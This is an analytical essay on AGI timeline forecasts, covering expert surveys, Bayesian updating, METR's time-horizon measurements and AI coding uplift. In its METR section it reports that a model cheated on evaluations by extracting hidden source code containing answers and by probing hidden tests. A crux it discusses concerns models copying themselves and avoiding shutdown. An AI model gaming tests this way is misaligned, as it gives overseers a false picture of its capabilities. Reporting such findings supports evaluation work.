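Critics objected that the slow scenario still involves a good deal of progress. Panellists who expected AI to stop improving had no lower option, and the label may have encouraged people to treat that progress as the minimum. One of the LEAP paper's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the scenario that fitted best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The reply is fair, but it means nobody can tell from a vote for "slow" whether the voter expects AI to stall or to do a day's programming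 on request.

The answers are also predicted shares of a future vote, though the institute first reported them as probabilities. On average, experts expected 28% of panellists to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be borderline and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of an intelligence explosion so obvious that everyone will call it rapid, and thinks that otherwise nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but only the second believes that most of the panel might vote for rapid.

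The institute has corrected its paper, but older copies with the original wording, a "23% chance", still circulate. Anyone who quotes that figure as the experts' probability of something like AGI by 2030 also overlooks that the rapid scenario requires very good robots.

Karger and colleagues offer a better guide to what superforecasters believe, because they used similar scenarios but asked how likely a panel of experts would be to judge each one the best match. On average, superforecasters gave 45.0% to slow progress and 12.6% to rapid, which leaves 42.4% for moderate. Economists gave 14.0% to rapid. Superforecasters therefore put the chance that the best match would be moderate or rapid at 55%. So generalists can expect AI to handle almost any week-long freelance programming job in 2030 and still put AGI in the 2040s.

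### How far the panel has moved

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, anchoring and selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and suggests that LEAP's repeated questions may help to separate genuine changes of mind from noise. Bad wording should distort the answers in roughly the same way each time a question is repeated, so a change between surveys is more trustworthy than the answers themselves.

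The best example so far comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked panellists in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, where AI would stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The writer Nate Silver uses this scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as the credit card; level 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 for something comparable to the rise of humans.

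Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, closing roughly half of the gap between the two groups. The superforecasters' most common choice was technology of the decade in 2025 and technology of the century in 2026. Across both groups, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered it by more than one level.

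In the second survey, superforecasters gave AI nearly a one-in-three chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040, seven years before their median date for AGI, so their late date does not mean they expect AI to be unimportant. Because the question was about impact, the rise in this probability between the surveys does not show how far their AGI dates moved over the same months. If the probability keeps rising in later surveys, that would suggest the panel reacts too slowly to news, because good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision.

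### Results that should move each side

The likelihood ratios here are rough judgements, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

If a model can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2027, that should favor the insiders' timelines by no more than about two to one, because the median superforecaster expects the same result just one year later. The evidence would be much stronger if, by the end of 2028, commercially available AI outperformed good professionals in several unrelated desk jobs, including the parts of those jobs that benchmarks leave out. Insiders might give that a 50% chance and generalists 10%, a ratio of five to one.

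If AI passed the eight-hour mark by the end of 2027 but still could not take over an ordinary desk job, such as an accountant's, without close supervision at the end of 2029, that would favour the generalists by about three to one. Surveys of work hours deserve less weight than either result, because firms could be slow to use an AGI that already existed, or quick to use assistants that were far from AGI.

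## How much an observation should move each side

A likelihood ratio of five to one sounds like strong evidence, but how far it should move someone depends on where that person starts.

### Updating in odds

The arithmetic is simplest with odds. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. To take account of a new observation, a forecaster multiplies the old odds by its likelihood ratio:

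new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a generalist gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and an insider gives it 80%. Both then see a result that is three times likelier if AGI arrives by 2035 than if it doesn't. The generalist's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is 25%. The insider's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, which is about 92%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has shrunk only from 70 percentage points to 67. A result three times likelier if AGI doesn't arrive by 2035 would instead lower the generalist to about 4% and the insider to about 57%, still leaving them more than 50 points apart.

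The insider's odds start out 36 times as high as the generalist's, and that ratio stays the same when both are multiplied by the same number. Their percentages can come close only when the evidence pushes both towards 0% or 100%. After three independent results of this strength in favour of early AGI, the generalist would still be at 75% and the insider at 99%. A generalist who went from 10% to 80% after one benchmark result would be treating that result as 36 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not, and hardly any benchmark result is that informative.

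An event and its absence usually carry different weights. If a result had a 60% chance of appearing with AGI near and a 20% chance with AGI far off, its appearance would favour early AGI by three to one, and its absence would favour late AGI by two to one (80% against 40%). If the chances were 3% and 1%, its appearance would still favour early AGI by three to one, but its absence would be almost no evidence either way. Spectacular but improbable events therefore make poor tests, because they will most likely not happen.

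### Results that both sides expect

Someone deciding which forecaster to trust needs the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasters gave the result, which is slightly different. Suppose the result has a 60% chance if AGI will arrive by 2035 and a 20% chance if it won't. The generalist should then have given the result a 24% chance and the insider 52%, because each allows for the possibility that the other is right about AGI. The result therefore favours the insider by only about 2.2 to one. Even the arrival of AGI by 2035 would favour the insider by no more than eight to one, and if AGI did not arrive by then, that would favour the generalist by 4.5 to one.

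A result that both forecasters thought equally likely cannot favour either of them. LEAP's question about 80% success on eight-hour software tasks is close to this case, because superforecasters and experts gave dates only two years apart (2028 and 2030) and both put AGI near mid-century. If a model reaches the mark in 2028, the superforecasters will have been right about software, and their AGI date will be no less plausible than before. Only a surprising date would be strong evidence. A 2028 result would be a better test of the superforecasters' forecast against the general public's, which had a median of 2037.

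We could learn more from the eight-hour mark if we knew how each side would change its AGI forecast after a model reached it. The Forecasting Research Institute published one median for the task and another for AGI, but no AGI date conditional on a model reaching the mark by, say, 2027. A conditional forecast would reveal the likelihood ratio a forecaster is using. A superforecaster who would raise their probability of AGI by some date from 10% to 12% is using a ratio of about 1.2, while an insider who would go from 80% to 92% is using a ratio of about three. Their ratios could differ this much even if they agreed on when a model will reach the mark.

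*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a debate between Tsvi and his colleague Abram, who gives roughly even odds that AI capable of rapid, open-ended self-improvement will exist by 2029. They agree that current models do badly on truly novel problems and need far more data than people do. Tsvi thinks that success on more and more tasks is only weak evidence that current methods can produce original ideas. Abram gives more weight to OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, because it showed that laboratories could change their methods when the old ones stopped producing gains. He also adjusted his view because of the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained small models to about the level of GPT-2 on no more text than a person might learn from. That result is useful because both men think it matters whether AI's need for so much data is fundamental.

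Abram also admits that his median is decades away after he talks with Tsvi and less than ten years away after he talks with Kokotajlo. If a conversation can move someone that far without any new result, the ratio that person assigns to the next result will not be very stable either.

### A search for questions that would settle an argument

The most thorough attempt to find such questions concerned AI risk, not AGI dates. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, mostly safety researchers and other specialists, were concerned.

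Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. They and the organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, and asked for the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened.

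By the end, the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly changed. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

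The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with the pair of participants in the middle of their ranking, to whom they gave the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake's chance of catastrophe | Yael's chance of catastrophe | Gap |
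|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities and Yael gave 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into about 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that probability, they expect the gap to shrink by about 5%, to 21.48 points. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale; a plain average of the gaps in the table gives about 21.7 points. Most of the expected agreement comes from the case where evaluators don't find the abilities, which would reassure Yael. Finding them would widen the gap.

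Answering some questions would, on average, widen the disagreement. The worst of these questions was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. Concerned participants would have changed their estimates a lot on that news, while most sceptics would not have changed theirs at all. Insiders' revisions to their own AGI dates may also widen the disagreement, since they could sway other insiders far more than generalists.

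The question about AI coding is the closest parallel to LEAP's software tasks. The median sceptic gave it a 70% chance of a positive answer, and the median concerned participant gave it 65%. Learning the answer would not have brought the typical pair closer together. Another popular indicator, US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year up to 2030, would not have changed the median forecast in either group. Many participants thought growth had little to do with AI risk, or that 4% was not very surprising.

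Near-term evidence should close more of the gap over AGI timelines than the 5% found for the risk dispute, though nobody has run the equivalent study to find out how much. Both groups in the risk study thought that AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work would probably exist by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed more about what would happen after that, and how soon. The sceptics' low starting estimates also limited how much they could expect to update. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later going above 1%. A generalist who gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance can consistently see up to a 20% chance of later reaching 50%. Evidence from before 2030 also bears more directly on forecasts for 2035 than on forecasts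 for 2100.

### Getting better questions from experts

For *Conditional Trees*, a related project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would change that probability substantially. Some events depended on earlier ones, so the answers formed a branching tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, which eight superforecasters then assessed.

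The researchers scored each question by how much the superforecasters expected its answer to change their minds. A score of 100% would mean the answer was as informative as knowing for certain whether AI causes extinction. They compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffective, scored 6.34%. The best popular question scored 0.28%, and one about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. Among questions resolving in 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

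The factor of nine is only a rough guide, because it comes from eight people making quick judgements about very small probabilities. The scores also measure how much each person would change their mind, and a question that moves everyone by the same amount may not reduce their disagreement. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to choose tests of AGI timelines by their popularity. McCaslin and colleagues rated a question about revenue from deep learning at 1.68%, well above every popular question, even though revenue sounds much less relevant to extinction than human-level intelligence does.

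Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs four of the new questions with the question about extinction. The public can forecast how likely extinction would be if each event happened and if it didn't. Similar pairs about AGI by 2035 would show which results matter to generalists and which to insiders.

### Published lists of indicators

Several writers have listed indicators for AGI itself. Steve Newman, who writes a newsletter on AI, published *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* around the start of 2025. On his slow path, AI in 2035 is at least as much a part of everyday life as the smartphone but has not upended the world. On his fast path, AI could replace people in over 95% of economic activity in as little as about four years. If the fast path was correct, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

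His indicators include:

- progress in reasoning that extends beyond mathematics and code
- agents that people trust with tasks lasting several hours
- adoption by ordinary users as well as enthusiasts
- rapid growth in spending on data centres
- at least one fundamental breakthrough a year, preferably in learning from experience

Newman thinks early AGI would need nearly all of these indicators, so the absence of one is more informative than its appearance. Suppose an indicator has a 95% chance of appearing if AGI is near and a 50% chance if it is far off. Its appearance favours early AGI by not quite two to one, but its absence favours late AGI by ten to one. Deciding whether an indicator has appeared is difficult because Newman gives no figure for how many people must use agents or how large a breakthrough must be, so two readers could score the same year differently. He also thought that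 the most important indicator, how much AI speeds up AI research, might never be visible outside the laboratories. METR's November report on Anthropic has since given outsiders at least a partial view.

*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, by contrast, proposes bets with numbers. The table gives its main bets, with rough judgements of how far each result should favour insiders or generalists.

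| Proposed result | Deadline | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue and the big technology companies' AI spending double in a year | End of 2026 | 1.5 to 1 for insiders | 1.5 to 1 for generalists |
| Frontier training runs take a quarter as long as equally large runs 18 months earlier, without a new generation of chip manufacturing | Mid-2027 | About even | About even |
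| Yearly revenue per Nvidia H100 chip passes $100,000, up from about $10,000 | End of 2027 | 5 to 1 for insiders | 1.2 to 1 for generalists |
| A top-three laboratory delays a frontier model by six months or more for safety reasons | January 2028 | About even | About even |
| Real GDP per head in a G7 country grows 6% a year for three years before general-purpose robots are common | None | Over 10 to 1 for insiders | About even |

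A bet can specify exact numbers and still be uninformative. As one commenter objected, training runs could get four times shorter because companies used more chips at once. A long safety delay could mean that a model was alarmingly capable or that regulators had become strict, and these explanations have different implications for timelines. The growth bet would be strong evidence if it came true, but generalists expect modest growth even with very capable AI, so its failure would not show whether AGI was near.

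The scoring rule is also inconsistent. It puts the median date for AGI in 2026–2029 if three of the five answers are optimistic, and after 2040 if any two are pessimistic. Three optimistic answers and two pessimistic ones meet both conditions.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The indicators' likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied together, because the indicators are not independent, even if we assume that AGI is near or that it is far off. *Five Hinge-Questions* points out that continued growth in computing power would make self-improving software more plausible, which would in turn make a jump in revenue more likely. Newman similarly expects better reasoning to make AI more robust.

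Suppose AI has a 90% chance of becoming very good at coding by 2028 if AGI is near, and a 30% chance if AGI is far off. Four indicators all depend on whether it does: test scores, surveys of programmers, sales of coding tools and the share of code that AI writes. Each has a 90% chance of rising sharply if AI is very good at coding, and a 20% chance otherwise. A sharp rise in any one of them favours near-term AGI by about two to one. If all four rise, multiplying the ratios gives nearly 17 to one, which would raise the generalist's probability of near-term AGI from 10% to 65%.

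The correct likelihood ratio is just under three to one, which raises the generalist's probability that AGI is near to only 25%. Four rising indicators make it almost certain that AI is good at coding, but AI being good at coding is only three times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. More indicators of the same kind could not raise the ratio above three.

Nobody can add up the effects of individual cruxes from the adversarial collaboration and conclude that five of them would close a quarter of the gap, because Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants what they would think if several surprising things happened together. The combined effect could be smaller or larger than the sum.

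A generalist who already accepts that AI will soon be very good at coding would learn little from another measure of coding ability. Evidence about the later steps would be more useful, such as whether agents that write excellent code also choose good experiments, or learn an unfamiliar desk job without someone redesigning it for them.

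## How long a task AI agents can finish

METR's time horizon is the closest the two sides have to a shared measure of what AI agents can do. Insiders have used it to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, and LEAP has asked its panel to forecast it. Since 2023, the longest horizons have grown from minutes to about a working week. But METR now struggles to measure them, and figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that agents manage only much shorter tasks in everyday work.

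### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, to time a task METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

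Next, an AI agent tries each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. It plots success against task length and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, it amounts to a simple rule:

odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^k

The exponent k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An 80% success rate is odds of four to one, so k is about 0.58. Doubling the length of a task therefore cuts the model's odds of success by a third, and the model should finish about 30% of 20-hour tasks.

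The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success has little to do with reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. The curve for Opus 4.5 implies a 99% success rate only on tasks of about seven seconds or less. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure 99% reliability properly, but the estimate shows that a five-hour horizon at 50% success is far from reliably completing five-hour tasks. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same.

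On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated how long a task 14 models could finish (METR, 2026). The first five rows of the table use those estimates, which METR made before correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March. The later values come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and The Decoder.

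| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
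| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | too uncertain to use |

The intervals widen because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR can't tell where a model starts to fail without tasks that the model fails, and only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The human completion times for long tasks are also less reliable, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

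The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the start date and the tasks used. METR's January figures give a doubling every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, which imply growth by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. The new task suite lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

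Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another reason to distrust the shortest doubling times. He dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models' horizons passed through most of this easier range between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, so any trend that starts in 2023 or early 2024 includes some of it.

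Progress was still fast afterwards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, both beyond the easy stretch, the horizon grew twelvefold in a year, doubling about every 3.3 months. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the true doubling time could be anywhere from two to five months.

The growth rate is nevertheless more trustworthy than any single horizon. If all of METR's human times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. An untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger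 people. In that case, its long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol had no usable value

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

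The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual rule, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not regard any of these values as robust. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lowest and highest are about a year and a half of progress apart.

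METR concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it can't test whether the trend is continuing, because it relies on the assumption that the trend continues.

### METR's November update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next set of results on 20 November 2026, using new tasks that would take people far longer. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

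A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates for recent years, which were 89 and 131 days, so the fast growth continued but did not clearly get faster. Press accounts instead compare it with METR's original estimate, which they give as four months when it was seven, and this makes it look like a slight acceleration. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. "A working week" is therefore partly a guess about how long people would take.

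The update also tested judgement, which insider timelines require AI to acquire before it can run research by itself. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

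Models did make some progress, though. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, and models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". An insider can reasonably point out that coding agents looked similarly unimpressive not long before they became useful. But companies improved those agents largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and it can take months to learn whether a research direction is good. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR included too few judgement tasks to establish a trend.

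### Scoring the panel's forecast

In April 2026, when the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what the record would be at the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'.

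The forecasts imply the horizon would double about every seven months, which was METR's long-run rate. But by April, METR's data for recent years already showed much faster growth. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 1.5 hours in late April to about 7.5 hours by the end of December.

Press accounts of the November update give no 80% horizon for GPT-6 Astra. If its 50% horizon is 40 hours and the ratio between its two horizons is as large as Opus 4.5's, its 80% horizon would be 3.7 hours. With the smallest ratio consistent with the Mythos Preview figures, it would be nearly eight hours. Either value would exceed all three median forecasts, so the panel probably underestimated progress. However, the official value for scoring the forecasts is still 3 hours 6 minutes, and the experts and superforecasters could still prove almost exactly right if METR publishes no higher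 figure before the question closes.

### What agents manage on real work

OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that their own staff gave to AI agents. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the author and investor Ramez Naam uses these rates to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

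Only the shorter figures come from measured success at these companies. Naam estimated the longer ones from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that every five points double the 80% horizon, a rule that fitted earlier models in METR's sample. If the rule no longer holds, the gap could be quite different. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America.

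Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for researchers who set vague or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools, which narrows the gap. OpenAI published its first success rates in September, then extended the series and revised its method in November, so the safest comparison uses only the November figures. Applying the rule behind METR's curve to those figures gives rough horizons, if we treat the two groups of tasks as single tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

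| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation gives about 16 minutes in October without any adjustment, so Naam's figure is plausible. It also supports his claim that the 80% horizon is growing slowly, since at the pace of those seven months it would take about 19 months to double. But the 50% horizon from the same data doubled in five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. METR expected horizons at different success rates to grow at a similar pace, and on OpenAI's real work they apparently did not.

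The 80% figure is also fragile, because it requires extending the curve to tasks roughly a tenth as long as those in the table. If agents had succeeded at 37% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, their implied 80% horizon would fall from 16 minutes to about 10. Better performance on long tasks flattens the curve, which wrongly makes the agents look less capable. Naam's estimate is better supported because he also had success rates for other task lengths.

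Small changes in how the same figures are extrapolated can move the forecast by about seven years. If the implied 80% horizon keeps doubling every 19 months, it will reach eight hours in 2034. If the odds of success on tasks of four to eight hours instead keep rising as they did between March and October, agents will pass 80% on those tasks in September 2027. Neither extrapolation is very reliable, and some of the tasks may be impossible, which would cap the success rate.

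Success also varies greatly by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that the rate was 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. It also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff now hand over harder tasks, but overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

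### Why METR expected a gap

METR times people who, like new hires or freelancers, don't know the project and have no earlier conversations to draw on. It has never claimed that an eight-hour horizon means an agent can do a professional's working day. Someone who knows the code may do the same task much faster, up to ten times faster by one estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own researchers, this difference alone could shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold.

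METR has to score its tasks automatically, so they are also tidier than most work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes other differences that METR itself had listed, including that the tasks never require agents to coordinate with others and seldom require them to economise on a limited resource. He concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, which goes too far. A model that fails well-specified ten-hour tasks is unlikely to manage vague ones of the same length, so the benchmark is at least a rough upper limit on what agents can do in similar work.

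Other evidence points to a gap between capability scores and performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

### The crux and its checkpoints

A constant gap would matter much less than a growing one. If real work always stayed 33 times behind the benchmark, it would be about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the latest rate. An insider could account for that by pushing every date back a year and a half. If the gap keeps growing, extending METR's trend will produce increasingly wrong dates, and the time-horizon anchor for the Automated Coder will lose most of its value. Faisal reports Naam's finding that the gap has roughly tripled since June, but with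 slow growth at 80% success and much faster growth at 50%, it is unclear whether the gap will keep growing.

The probabilities below are rough judgements of what each side should expect. They apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development and METR and the companies keep publishing comparable figures.

| Result | Deadline | Insiders | Generalists | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
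| METR reports an 80% horizon of at least 7 hours | End of 2026 | 50% | 25% | 2 to 1 for insiders | 1.5 to 1 for generalists |
| OpenAI's agents succeed at 80% of real research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | End of 2027 | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 for insiders | 2 to 1 for generalists |
| METR's staff find at least half of AI-designed evaluations good enough to use | End of 2028 | 70% | 35% | 2 to 1 for insiders | About 2 to 1 for generalists |
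| Agents at two leading laboratories succeed at 80% of real tasks that take a person a week | End of 2029 | 80% | 30% | Nearly 3 to 1 for insiders | 3.5 to 1 for generalists |

The 2027 result would be the most useful early test, because the two ways of extending OpenAI's figures give dates for it that are years apart. Success in 2029 would not favour insiders more strongly, because many generalists also expect agents to be good at week-long programming by then or soon after. But if agents still could not do a week of real work at the end of 2029, after three more years of rising benchmark horizons, that would count much more strongly against the insider view.

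## Automation of software engineering

An agent's time horizon describes what it can finish alone on a test, whereas the Automated Coder is a claim about a company, namely that it would sooner lose its engineers than its AI coding tools. People often confuse four things when they argue about how close it is:

- the share of code that AI writes
- how much faster AI makes individual developers
- how much more finished software reaches users
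- whether a company could manage without its engineers

AI can write all of the code while people still do most of the work. If half of a project is coding, as in the earlier example, an agent that did the coding instantly would write 100% of the code but only double the project's speed.

Even a huge speed-up would not prove that AI could work alone, as a reader of the AI Futures Project's August update objected. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people had to do the other 5%, a team would work 20 times as fast, which is Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder, yet agents working alone would finish nothing. The forecasters avoid this objection by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. They may well be right, but no measurement of uplift can test that assumption.

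Finished software is a better guide because somebody has to specify, review, test and release it, so output can't grow much unless AI helps with those steps too. Whether a company could manage without its engineers is almost the milestone itself, but a company could pass the milestone and still keep them if people and AI together did better than AI alone.

### The share of code that AI writes

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market prospectus. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that from July through September, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment note from earlier in the year, put Claude's share at over 80% and the increase in code per engineer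 at eightfold, though its baseline was 2021–2024.

Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution" or show how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. Several of the company's internal figures also lack third-party verification. The two headline numbers are hard to reconcile. If each engineer now contributes 45 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes exactly 90% of it, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times an engineer's entire 2024 contribution, although engineers now write less by hand. Either Claude's share is closer to 98%, or the two figures measure different things.

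Outside the laboratories, AI writes a large share of code, but output has risen much less. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study of 30 million sets of code changes by 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but this raised quarterly output by only 3.6%.

### How much faster developers work

The best-known trial found that AI made developers slower. Between February and June 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list their upcoming tasks, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' estimates of AI's effect on their time were about 40 percentage points too favourable. Coding agents have since improved so much that the result is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good reason to distrust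 developers' estimates of their own speed.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before, and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. The commonly quoted speedup range of 1.04x to 1.2x comes from these two estimates. It understates the uncertainty because it isn't a confidence interval. The confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

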